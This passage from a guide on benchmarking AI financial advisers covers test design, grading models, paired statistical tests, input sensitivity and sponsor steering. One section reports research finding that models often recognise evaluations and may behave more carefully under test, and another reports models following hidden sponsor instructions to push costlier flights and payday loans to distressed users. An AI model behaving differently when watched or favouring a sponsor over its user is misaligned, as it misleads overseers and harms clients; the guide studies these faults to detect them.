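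Expert prompts helped with some of these problems. Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the respondents' messages with one that listed all the relevant financial facts, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. Spending then fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they report that the share of withdrawals at or below 4% dropped from 98% to 9%, but portfolios drifted as much as before.

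There is only weak evidence that members just need to supply more facts. When the researchers added the missing facts to the respondents' own messages and asked for figures directly, the 98% fell only to 92%, so most of the improvement in withdrawals must have come from the expert prompt's assumptions and framing. The result is also partly circular, because the prompt mentions the theory that the researchers grade against. Still, a pension scheme can add such instructions itself, so members wouldn't have to write expert prompts to benefit.

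The simulations also produced wealth gaps between groups, of 4–5% in the March version and 4–6% in the July version. Using only women's messages left people with 4.1% less at age 60 than using only men's, a difference of about $60,000. The gap was also 4.1% for people who got at least one question wrong on a financial literacy test, and 5.7% for people who had not used AI for financial advice before. Lower recommended equity shares explain most of the first two gaps, and lower recommended saving explains the third. The estimates are fairly rough. The standard error of the gender gap is 1.6 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be between 1% and 7%.

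In the experiment with gender labels, wording accounted for two-thirds of the gender difference and the label for one-third, but the experiment covered only one year's advice. A woman's wording lowered the recommended share in diversified equities by 0.96 points, and a female label lowered it by 0.54. Vereckey applies the split to the gap in wealth, as the March version did, but according to the July version, the experiment doesn't break down the lifetime gap. The experiment measured the response to an explicit statement of gender, whereas real messages may reveal gender in subtler ways.

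A newer model did not fix the weaknesses. The researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and got similar results, including the sharp cuts after job loss and the drifting portfolios. A scheme shouldn't assume that an upgrade will fix a weakness found in its benchmark.

*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE institute in Frankfurt, is less favourable to the models. The study put one portfolio problem to leading models for 21 countries, in each country's own language, and got nearly the same advice everywhere. The models followed ordinary retail advice instead of academic finance, and failed to use the household's balance sheet even when the question stated it. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Choukhmane and colleagues drew their favourable conclusion from broad patterns that most retail advice would also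 match. They too found rules of thumb when they looked at individual recommendations, which a benchmark that reports only averages would miss.

### Human advisers as the yardstick

King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models assessed the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose from seven portfolios. Most of the models were more cautious than the advisers, but this did not reduce long-term volatility much. The most cautious set-up would have turned £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation.

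The human advisers appear clearly ahead only before fees are deducted. With a typical fee of 1% a year, their figure fell to about £190,300, while the researchers applied no fee to the AI's figure. A scheme that uses human advisers as a benchmark has to decide in advance whether to compare the recommendations alone or what the member ends up with, because that choice can reverse the ranking.

Like the Canadian advisers mentioned earlier, the advisers in this study seemed to project their own preferences onto clients. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, found much the same in an online experiment, although the professionals' recommendations broadly followed portfolio theory. One adviser's answer is therefore a poor answer key for a benchmark. Five advisers working separately on the same case give a range of answers, and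 its width shows how much room for judgement the case leaves.

One GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If advisers recommended 40% in shares for a cautious client and 80% for a bold one, a model that swapped the two recommendations would have the same spread. Recommendations therefore have to be compared client by client to detect such errors.

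For its 2026 comparison of AI guidance with human advice, the consultancy Aon took real members' retirement packs, asked an AI system the questions those members might ask, and compared the output with the advice they had received, including transcripts of calls with advisers and the written recommendations (Stapleton, *AI will become 'significant part' of how members navigate retirement, Aon says*). Aon used a secure version of GPT 5.1 (Marchant, 2026, *Aon research points to ‘mixed’ results on AI investment advice*).

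Aon praised the AI for its clear explanations but found wrong calculations and speculation presented as fact (mallowstreet, *Pension firms find AI useful*). The AI gave different recommendations on different occasions when given the same information. A customer could steer it towards a preferred choice with very little prompting, whereas human advisers challenged customers' views much more firmly.

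Aon has a commercial interest in this result because it sells advice. MoneyAge's *AI could reshape retirement planning but raises new risks* says the report treats regulated advice as the benchmark and recommends that schemes strengthen access to advisers. Aon also supplies an online tool for comparing retirement options, which more than 60 of its clients use, according to a sponsored article, Professional Pensions' *Is technology helping DB members make better decisions on their retirement options?* Anyone can check a calculation or run the same question twice, so findings from those tests don't depend on treating the adviser as right. The claim that humans challenge customers better depends much more on Aon's judgement. Press accounts of the report give no error rates, so they are useful for choosing which faults to test for but not for estimating how common those faults are.

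### Choosing the reference cases

The pension scheme's benchmark has 400 cases: 240 typical, 100 rare and 60 involving vulnerable members. For the typical cases, staff can group past questions by the member's age, pay and savings, and pick some from every large group. Rare cases test rules that seldom apply. One might involve a member who changed employers in June and has already paid $15,000 into her old plan, which counts toward the $24,500 limit covering both plans. Vulnerable members include the recently bereaved, people with expensive debts, and those whose relatives are pressing them to withdraw money. In many of these cases the right response is to pass the member to a person, and the answer key should record that.

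Staff who write the benchmark questions themselves will probably make them too clear. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked people to describe their finances, answers averaged 43 words and only 34% included a dollar amount. Vereckey gives a typical example: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?" It leaves out the person's age, debts and reason for saving. A good adviser would ask about these, so the benchmark needs to give credit for asking, and each case needs a prepared answer in case the adviser asks.

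The log is the best source of wording. Like the researchers, the scheme can keep a member's phrasing but change the figures, which also helps to protect her privacy. A scheme that hasn't launched its adviser yet can ask 50 or 100 members to write questions.

Some cases should run for several turns. The researchers tested only opening messages, so their results are little evidence of what happens when someone pushes back. Aon's finding suggests a test in which the client says she wants to cash in her whole pension to buy a boat, hears the objections and insists. Graders can then record whether the adviser still explains the tax bill on the third exchange.

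The reviewer should keep about 100 of the 400 cases secret from the owner's team and the supplier's staff, who may otherwise tailor the adviser to the test, usually without meaning to cheat. A developer who sees that the adviser failed the case of the 60-year-old will add an instruction about people aged 60 to 63, and the adviser will pass next time whether or not it has improved elsewhere. If the adviser fails fewer of the open cases but no fewer of the secret ones, the team has probably been tailoring it to the open cases. The cases won't stay secret indefinitely because the supplier's computers receive every case the scheme runs, so the contract should forbid training on them and the reviewer should replace some each year. The reviewer should add new cases after a version comparison, not during one, because both versions must be tested on the same cases.

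### Grading by people or by a model

Reading 400 replies at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, so the people running many schemes will want a second language model to grade them. This works best for narrow tasks, such as extracting the contribution limit from a reply so that ordinary software can compare it with the correct limit. Even extraction adds some noise: when Choukhmane and colleagues converted the same written advice into numbers five times, the equity share typically varied by 1.6 points.

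A grading model can seem accurate and still give misleading results. Suppose 12 of the 400 replies break a hard rule. The grader catches ten of them and wrongly flags 2% of the 388 good replies, which is about eight. It reports 18 failures, and nearly half are false. A person should therefore read every reply the grader flags, which takes three hours.

The two failures the grader missed are harder to find. Checking a random 50 of the 382 replies it passed would turn up at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. A better check is for staff to take 50 good replies, insert one mistake into each, such as last year's contribution limit, and see how many the grader catches. If it misses ten, its failure count is probably too low by about a fifth.

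People are still better than models at judging whether advice suits the client. Two people should grade each reply separately, without knowing whether it came from the old version, the new version or a human adviser. The grading model should also stay the same from round to round. If the supplier withdraws it, staff need to regrade the previous round's replies with the replacement, or they will mistake a change in the grader for a change in the AI adviser.

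### Rerunning the benchmark and comparing versions

The scheme should rerun the benchmark every three months, and whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on. The quarterly runs catch unannounced changes, and a run in early January catches outdated limits. Before an update, staff should run the same cases on the old and new versions in the same week.

If 12 of the 400 replies from the old version break a hard rule, the failure rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Members experience a different rate because the benchmark deliberately includes many difficult cases. Suppose the 12 failures are 3 of the 240 typical cases, 6 of the 100 rare ones and 3 of the 60 vulnerable ones. If live questions are 90% typical, 7% rare and 3% vulnerable, the expected live rate is about 1.7%, or about 340 of the scheme's 20,000 recommendations a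 year.

With the new version, 24 replies break a rule.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 372 | 16 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 8 |

The obvious test compares 3% with 6% as if they came from two separate groups of 400 cases. It gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two versions were equally good. A more exact calculation gives 0.06, so the analyst's choice of formula determines whether the result is significant at the customary 5% level.

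The cases are the same both times, though, and a paired test uses that. The 372 cases that passed twice and the 8 that failed twice say nothing about which version is better. Only the 20 that changed do. If the versions were equally good, each of those would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, is

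2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 20 tosses. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It detects the decline better because it removes the variation in how hard the cases are. With separate groups, chance alone would move the difference in failures by about 5.9 cases (one standard deviation), but with pairs it is only about 4.5, and the observed difference is 12 either way.

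Some of the 20 changes will be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The test is still valid, because random changes should go in each direction about equally often. Related cases are a bigger problem. If ten of the 16 new failures come from the same wrong limit for people in their early sixties, they are one fault, and the p-value overstates the evidence of a general decline. Someone should read all 16 failures before quoting the p-value. Running the benchmark frequently also produces more false alarms, which the thresholds for stopping the system have to allow for.

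Random variation matters more when comparing recommended portfolios. Choukhmane and colleagues sent each person's messages to GPT-5.2 five times and found that the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the five replies. The difference between one reply from the old version and one from the new would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points even if nothing had changed, so a 5-point shift for one client is little evidence of a change. Across 400 clients, the average difference has a standard error of about half a point, so an average shift of 2 points would be clear evidence.

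Suppose the supplier fixes the fault, and the scheme tests the repaired version on 300 new cases without a failure. A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So this result rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 20,000 recommendations a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 failures. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* cases with no failures is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

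### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that the adviser responds to a reference case as it would to a real member, which may not be true if it can recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models did less well on ordinary chats than on records of AI agents carrying out tasks, which is somewhat reassuring for a scheme whose adviser only chats. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

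A model that recognises a neatly written case as a test might still give its usual advice. It might also calculate more carefully, or add warnings it would leave out for a member typing on her phone, and the benchmark would then overstate the service's safety. The scheme can check for this by submitting 100 cases in two versions, one laid out neatly and one with the same facts in a member's own words, and comparing the failures pair by pair.

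A benchmark that resembles live use gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Staff should run the cases through the same screen or connection that members use, with the same hidden instructions and fund documents, and spread them over normal hours instead of sending 400 at midnight. Invented clients need ordinary names and untidy figures such as $41,870, because clients called "Test User 7" who all earn exactly $50,000 would make the test obvious.

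The most reliable check is to grade real recommendations as well. The reviewer can draw 300 from the log each quarter, with names removed, and apply the hard rules to them. If the benchmark implies a live failure rate of 1.7% but 15 of the 300 (5%) fail, the scheme should trust the live figure and find out which members' questions the benchmark doesn't represent.

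## Testing what drives a recommendation

An adviser can ignore most of what members tell it and still give acceptable replies, so grading the replies one at a time can miss the problem. Suppose it recommends 60% in shares to both a 35-year-old and a 62-year-old with the same savings. Each recommendation may be defensible, and only comparing them shows that age made no difference. An institution can find faults like this by changing a fact and seeing what happens to the recommendation, even if it doesn't know the right answer.

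### Changing one fact at a time

Input sensitivity is how much a recommendation changes when one fact about the person changes and the rest stay fixed. The pension scheme can measure it by running a reference case, such as a 45-year-old who earns $70,000 and has $120,000 saved, and then running it again with one fact changed.

| Change to the profile | What should happen to the advice | What a failure would suggest |
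|---|---|---|
| She is 60, not 45 | Less in shares | The adviser ignores the time left to retirement |
| She owes $8,000 on a credit card at 24% | Pay off the card before making extra contributions | It ignores debt |
| She wants to retire at 60, not 67 | A higher contribution | It ignores her goal |
| Her husband has a large guaranteed pension | As much in shares or more | It treats her savings as the couple's only income |
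| The same facts come in a different order | No change | Position in the message affects the advice |

Competent people will disagree about how much the advice should change in these cases, but seldom about the direction. Staff should write down the expected direction before they run the test, since almost any change looks reasonable to someone trying to explain it afterwards.

A single pair of replies proves little, because a language model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. With the standard deviation of 6.5 points that Choukhmane and colleagues found, detecting a 5-point change for one member takes about 14 replies to each version. Running 100 different members once in each version measures the average change to within about 2 points. The average can hide members whose advice moved in the wrong direction, so staff should also rerun the cases with the largest such moves.

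The lender's test is easier because its scoring model returns the same number every time it scores the same application. The lender can raise the recorded income of 1,000 past applicants by 10% and count how many get a higher estimated risk of default. Few or none should, because earning slightly more is not a good reason to refuse someone credit.

The rest of the profile has to stay in place during these tests. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three older models fill in an investor questionnaire while playing a person with one assigned trait. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 13 for someone of below-average wealth to 30 for someone of above-average wealth. The model could therefore take account of wealth when given no other trait, but this is a poor guide to how it uses wealth when the client has also stated how much risk she wants.

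### How much weight the risk answer carries

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, measured input sensitivity across a whole population. They invented 1,000 clients, gave four OpenAI models each client's profile and a list of 20 investment products, and asked for a portfolio in percentages. The profiles covered age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and investment timeline, among other facts. Ross and Lo made age, income and savings almost uncorrelated, because if the older clients had also been richer, they could not have told whether a model was responding to age or wealth.

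They then fitted a much simpler model, called a surrogate, which predicted the recommended percentage in each asset class from the client's facts. The surrogate was either a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a form of linear regression, whichever predicted better on clients it had not been fitted to. It also shows how much each fact contributed to the predictions. Scaled to add up to one, these contributions are importance shares, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, and their concentration is the sum of their squares:

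*FC* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

*FC* is the sum of the squared importance shares, so it would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten facts mattered equally and 1 if one fact decided everything. In GPT-4o's advice on stocks, risk tolerance had an importance share of 0.882. Its square is 0.778, nearly all of the *FC* of 0.780 that Ross and Lo report. In GPT-5.4's advice, the share was 0.553, which contributes 0.306. If nine other facts split the remainder evenly, they would add 0.022, for an *FC* of about 0.33.

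The number means little unless the surrogate predicts the advice well. For GPT-4o's advice on shares, the surrogate accounted for 88% of the variation between clients, so a rule based mostly on the client's risk answer comes close to reproducing the model's advice. Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse.

The table shows the share of the surrogate's predictive weight that went to risk tolerance, with and without a requirement that the model search the web first.

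| Model | Shares, no search | Shares, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Ross and Lo put the weight on risk tolerance at 57–88% for most models, and say GPT-5.4 spread its weight more widely. Their appendix, the source of these figures, gives an even lower weight for GPT-5.4 Mini's advice on shares. A safer summary is that risk tolerance carried more than half the weight in every model's advice on shares, and that the newer models relied on it less than GPT-4o did.

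Web search helped unevenly. With search, risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% of the weight in GPT-4o's advice on cash and savings, but it gained weight in GPT-5.4 Mini's advice on both shares and bonds. The paper's text gives a 16% rise in GPT-4o's concentration for shares, which is probably a sign error, because the top factor's weight fell from 0.882 to 0.808, implying a drop in concentration of about 16%. Search also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client. An institution that relies on search should check the log to confirm that the model searched, since it almost never did when the prompt merely allowed or encouraged it.

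High concentration isn't always a fault. Whether the client had an education goal accounted for 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts. The product list included a college savings plan, so a good human adviser would have done much the same. The institution therefore has to decide which facts should matter for each decision before it interprets the score.

It may also be appropriate for risk tolerance to dominate. Ross and Lo cite an earlier study of 32 models that found the same pattern and judged it broadly appropriate, since portfolio theory ties the share in equities to a person's dislike of risk. But the life-cycle formula used earlier to judge the 60-year-old's portfolio supports this only in part, because future income can have a larger effect. Lowering her dislike of risk from 8 to 3 multiplies the recommended share by 2.7, while raising the value of her future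 income from one to nine times her savings, a ratio a young worker might have, multiplies it by 5. Suitability also depends on a client's capacity to bear losses, and the risk question measures only her willingness.

The exact percentages depend on the invented clients. Sampling their facts almost independently can produce a 25-year-old with $8 million in savings, and a fact that varies more widely in the sample can influence the advice more. A scheme repeating the test should use the ranges found among its own members. It also needs to test its own adviser, because all four models here came from one company.

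### The same person, asked twice

Heavy reliance on one answer matters more if people don't give that answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts with a US household survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from none to substantial. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer than in 2007.

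The researchers took 800 of these households and wrote two profiles for each. Both gave the household's 2007 age, education, income and wealth. Only the risk answer differed, with one profile using the answer from 2007 and the other the answer from 2009. The researchers then asked seven models what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in shares. They call the average difference between the two recommendations the "swing". For 200 households, they also sent each prompt twice to see how much the advice varied when the prompt stayed the same.

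| Model | Average swing | Swing when the answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

These models would pass an ordinary consistency test, because they give nearly the same recommendation each time they get the same prompt. But their recommendations swing with the client's own answer. Rewording the prompt in three ways changed the size of each model's swing by less than 3 points.

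The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some of the people surely did change their minds about risk. Bakshi and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 171 people in a Swiss and German study. These people had rated their willingness to take financial risk from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The change in rating moved the advice by 11 to 18 points, so the crisis is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though people can also change their minds without a crisis.

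Younger clients got the least stable advice. Averaged across the models, the swing was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. The younger households changed their answers more often, and the models also adjusted their advice by more in response.

### How far the advice should have moved

Some movement is right, since a client who really has become more cautious should hold fewer shares. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much is justified using classical test theory, which treats an answer as a person's true attitude plus random noise. The best estimate of her attitude then lies between what she said and what her other facts would lead one to expect. The weight on the surprising part of her answer is

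λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

where ρ is the answer's reliability, measured by the correlation between the two interviews, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict. In the US survey ρ was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, so λ = 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33.

The four answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). If a member's age, income and wealth predict a 2 and she answers 3, the estimate of her attitude is 2 + 0.33 × 1 = 2.33. An adviser that recommends 28 points more in shares for each level would add 28 points if it took her answer at face value, but only about 9 if it allowed for noise.

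By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. The estimate assumes that the noise is unrelated to the person's attitude and to the other facts about her, that the advice changes linearly with the answer, and that every difference between the two interviews is noise. It also requires knowing how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer. The researchers approximated this by telling each model that the answers were very reliable, but a model might disregard that statement or take it as a request to give the answer more weight.

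The result depends most on reliability. If reliability were 0.57, as in the six-month study, the models would overreact by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, which is higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of, six models would still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by about the right amount. So the models probably react too strongly, but how much is uncertain. Measuring the swings requires none of these assumptions, and institutions should monitor those figures.

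These findings don't show that the models are worse than human advisers, and the researchers don't claim that they do. They cite work by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did. The researchers' own study recorded recommendations but not what happened to anyone's savings, so it doesn't measure harm.

### Warning the model or asking the client

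The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues told the models that answers to the risk question were unreliable and that about four in ten people changed theirs. The swing fell by 4 to 9 points in six of the seven models. But clients who had said they would take no financial risk were now advised to hold 22% in shares, on average, instead of 4%, while the recommended allocation to shares for the boldest clients fell by 6 to 8 points. The models had moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. That might be a correction for a client who refused risk by mistake, but it overrules a client who meant her answer, on a matter that is hers to decide.

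Asking the client works better, at least in a scripted test. The models were given 200 households' previous answers alongside a new one. In one version of the script, the new answer was a level higher or lower, and when asked about it, the client said she had misunderstood and her old answer still held. In another, she said the change was deliberate. A good adviser should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second.

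| What the model had to go on | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and a warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| One clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning reduces the figures in both columns equally because it doesn't help the model tell the two clients apart, while asking the question provides the information needed to do so. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so an institution could ask the question on a form.

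Live results will be worse, because the researchers wrote consistently clear replies for the client and gave the adviser the question to ask. Real members may say "I'm not sure, what do most people pick?", and some may defend a mistake to avoid looking foolish. The pension scheme could try the question on 200 returning members and count how many replies settle the matter.

A new member has no earlier answer to compare with, so the scheme can ask her several questions about risk and average her answers. If one question has a reliability of 0.47, a textbook formula gives the average of three equally good ones a reliability of 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73. Nobody has yet tested this remedy on these models. The researchers tried adding three questions about specific investments, which made the advice more cautious without clearly making it steadier relative to the differences between people.

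### Sensible on average, unstable for one person

These swings are compatible with the finding by Choukhmane and colleagues that AI advice follows broad life-cycle principles. Suppose 100 members answer the risk question again, 20 of them one level higher and 20 one level lower, and the adviser moves the recommended share by 28 points for each one-level change. The average recommended share stays the same, but individual members' shares move up or down by an average of 11 points. A benchmark that reports only averages by age would miss these swings. In the US survey, the average answer did change little, from 1.72 to 1.83 on the four-level scale.

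The life-cycle simulation also hides the problem because it drew new messages for each person every year, so one year's odd answer would largely cancel out another's. A member who asks once and then leaves her savings alone keeps the allocation that one answer produced. If she has $50,000 saved, a difference of 28 percentage points in the share allocation is $14,000. If shares then fell by 20%, choosing one statement on the form instead of the one next to it would change her loss by $2,800.

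The pension scheme can run this audit cheaply. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on 47,264 requests, although they asked for a single number and full replies would cost more. With 200 returning members, two real answers from each and every prompt run twice, the scheme needs 800 requests per round. It should report the swing next to the same-prompt figure, because a 12-point swing is stronger evidence of an effect when repeating the same prompt shifts the recommendation by 1 point than when it shifts it by 10.

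### Steering towards what pays the provider

An adviser can respond sensibly to every fact about a client and still favour products that earn money for the company behind it. The best-documented case is Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an ordinary robo-adviser that advertised no advisory fee. In June 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, charged three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over the service. Its portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash from March 2015 to November 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

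The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab moved cash from clients' portfolios to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab had told clients that a disciplined method of portfolio construction determined the amount of cash. Its internal data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) adds that, in the SEC's account, the cash made up for the advisory fee Schwab didn't charge. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

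Suppose a client has $50,000, with 15% of it in cash, and the bank keeps 2 percentage points of the interest on that cash. The provider earns 2% of $7,500, or $150 a year, which equals a 0.3% advisory fee on the whole account. The client never sees this charge, and changing her age in a test wouldn't reveal it, because the rule could respond correctly to age while holding too much cash for everyone.

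To catch this, the institution has to look at revenue. The contract can require the supplier to disclose what it and its affiliates earn from each product, including interest on cash. Staff then calculate the supplier's revenue from each recommended portfolio and from an alternative with the same risk, such as the plan's target-date fund. If the recommendations consistently earn the supplier more, the supplier should have to explain why they are also better for members.

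### Sponsored recommendations by language models

A sentence in a language model's hidden instructions can change what it recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which most of 23 models had favoured a sponsor. The instructions made the model a travel-booking assistant and named three airlines as sponsors. A customer then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight at $1,200–1,500 and another on a comparable schedule at $500–700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time on average, with a range of 17% to 81% across models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o averaged 53%.

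Many of these models are small or old, and they were tested on booking flights, not planning retirements, so the rates won't carry over to a pension adviser. The pattern is more useful for designing tests. In GPT-3.5, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by 7 points at most, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. A test that varied only the size of the commission would have found almost nothing, and so would one that used only poor customers. An institution needs to compare advice with and without the sponsorship, for clients at several levels of wealth.

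In another part of the study, the researchers instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did in 958 of 1,000. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the software counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. The researchers read 30 replies by hand and estimate that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 replies would rule out only error rates above about 10%. Even so, a lender whose call-centre software suggests repayment plans should test how it responds to customers in distress, because they are the least able to shop around.

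The choice of grader also altered the results. For identical replies from the open-weight models, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the grading model. In an early run, the grader had too little room to finish its reasoning and marked everything "unclear", which gave a rate of 4.7%. An institution can avoid most of these grading problems by having the adviser return a product code with each recommendation and counting the codes with ordinary software.

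Instructing GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%. Asking it instead for a neutral comparison table, and then the cheapest acceptable flight, cut the rate to zero. The price rule accounts for much of this drop, since using it without the table cut the open-weight models' average from 47% to 2%. The pension scheme could require its adviser to list the fees of similar funds before choosing one. Comparing fees helps in choosing between two funds that track the same index, but it doesn't help much in choosing between shares and bonds.

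### Swapping names and fees

Suppose the plan's menu has two funds tracking the same index. The supplier's parent company runs one and charges 0.30% a year, while an unrelated company charges 0.05% for the other. Staff run 200 cases in three versions.

| Version | Affiliate's fee | Other fund's fee | Replies recommending the dearer fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names and fees | 0.30% | 0.05% | 76 of 200 |
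| Fees swapped | 0.05% | 0.30% | 6 of 200 |
| Invented names | 0.30% | 0.05% | 9 of 200 |

In these invented results, the adviser's recommendations respond to fees except when the affiliate charges them. Counts of 76, 70 and 73 would instead show that the adviser gives fees little weight whoever charges them, which also harms members but needs a different fix. The test needs the version with invented names because a model may have learned a well-known fund's true fee and may therefore treat the swapped one as an error.

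These cases are again best run on the screen that members use, because *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes earlier findings that a chatbot can answer differently there than through its programming interface. The wording also needs checking, because an adviser can name the right fund while praising the other. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to persuade people to buy sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language far more often when describing those books, and in one condition wrote about 67 more words on each. They also attached more warnings to the alternatives. When the instructions didn't ask for persuasion, the differences nearly vanished. Counting the words and warnings for each fund is a simple way to look for the same pattern in a log.

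### Preferences that nobody paid for

A model may favour a product even when no sponsor has influenced it. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) argues that a model's own leanings, such as a preference for technology companies, can override the investment theme a firm has asked for. Studies reviewed in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) found that models favour the shares of large companies. If the affiliate's fund holds large companies, this preference would look like steering. Running the same model without the supplier's instructions helps distinguish the two, because a preference that persists comes from the model itself.

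*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) used name swaps to test whether nine models favoured Bitcoin. The models ranked eight assets, including cash, Treasury bills and gold, from most to least reliable as money. Each asset was listed with attributes such as government backing or a fixed supply. Hiding or changing the names never moved an asset by more than one place, but giving Bitcoin the attributes of a Treasury bill raised it by up to two places. An invented asset called "Bitstone", with Bitcoin's attributes, ranked about where Bitcoin did. The models were therefore responding mostly to the attributes. The experiment changed several attributes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

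The purpose stated in the question made a bigger difference. Bitcoin's average rank was 5.0 out of 8 as reliable money and 6.1 as a reserve asset, but 1.2 when the prompt cast the model as an autonomous economic agent. A steering test that uses only "Which fund is safest?" may therefore miss a preference that appears when a member asks "Which fund will grow the most?", so it needs to include both questions.

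Wu also showed that someone with access to a model's internals can change its advice without changing the prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, he found an internal feature that responds to text about Bitcoin. Strengthening it raised Bitcoin's average share of the recommended portfolio from 8.5% to 13.7% across 324 investor profiles, and suppressing it lowered the share to 3.9%. He doesn't suggest that any provider does this. If one did, nothing unusual would appear in a log of prompts, but the change could be detected by comparing recommendations from before and after it, since strengthening the feature raised Bitcoin's share for 182 profiles and lowered it for only 14.

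An institution can also limit the damage from steering it hasn't detected. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) treats a model's portfolio as a draft. Ordinary software checks the draft against fixed caps on risk, fees and concentration, and adjusts it if it exceeds any of them. A fee cap of 0.2% would stop the affiliate's 0.30% fund from reaching any member. Caps don't prevent steering that stays within them, though. For example, a 30% limit on cash would have allowed all the Schwab portfolios.

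## Tracking credit recommendations against repayments

A lender can check its credit recommendations against repayments only after a year or more. Until then, it has to rely on weaker evidence.

### What the lender learns, and when

| Time after application | What staff can measure | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Applicant mix, missing data | A broken data feed, a new type of applicant |
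| Weeks | Approval rate, overrides | A cutoff that no longer fits, officers who distrust the score |
| 3 to 6 months | Missed early payments | Fraud, loans that were never affordable |
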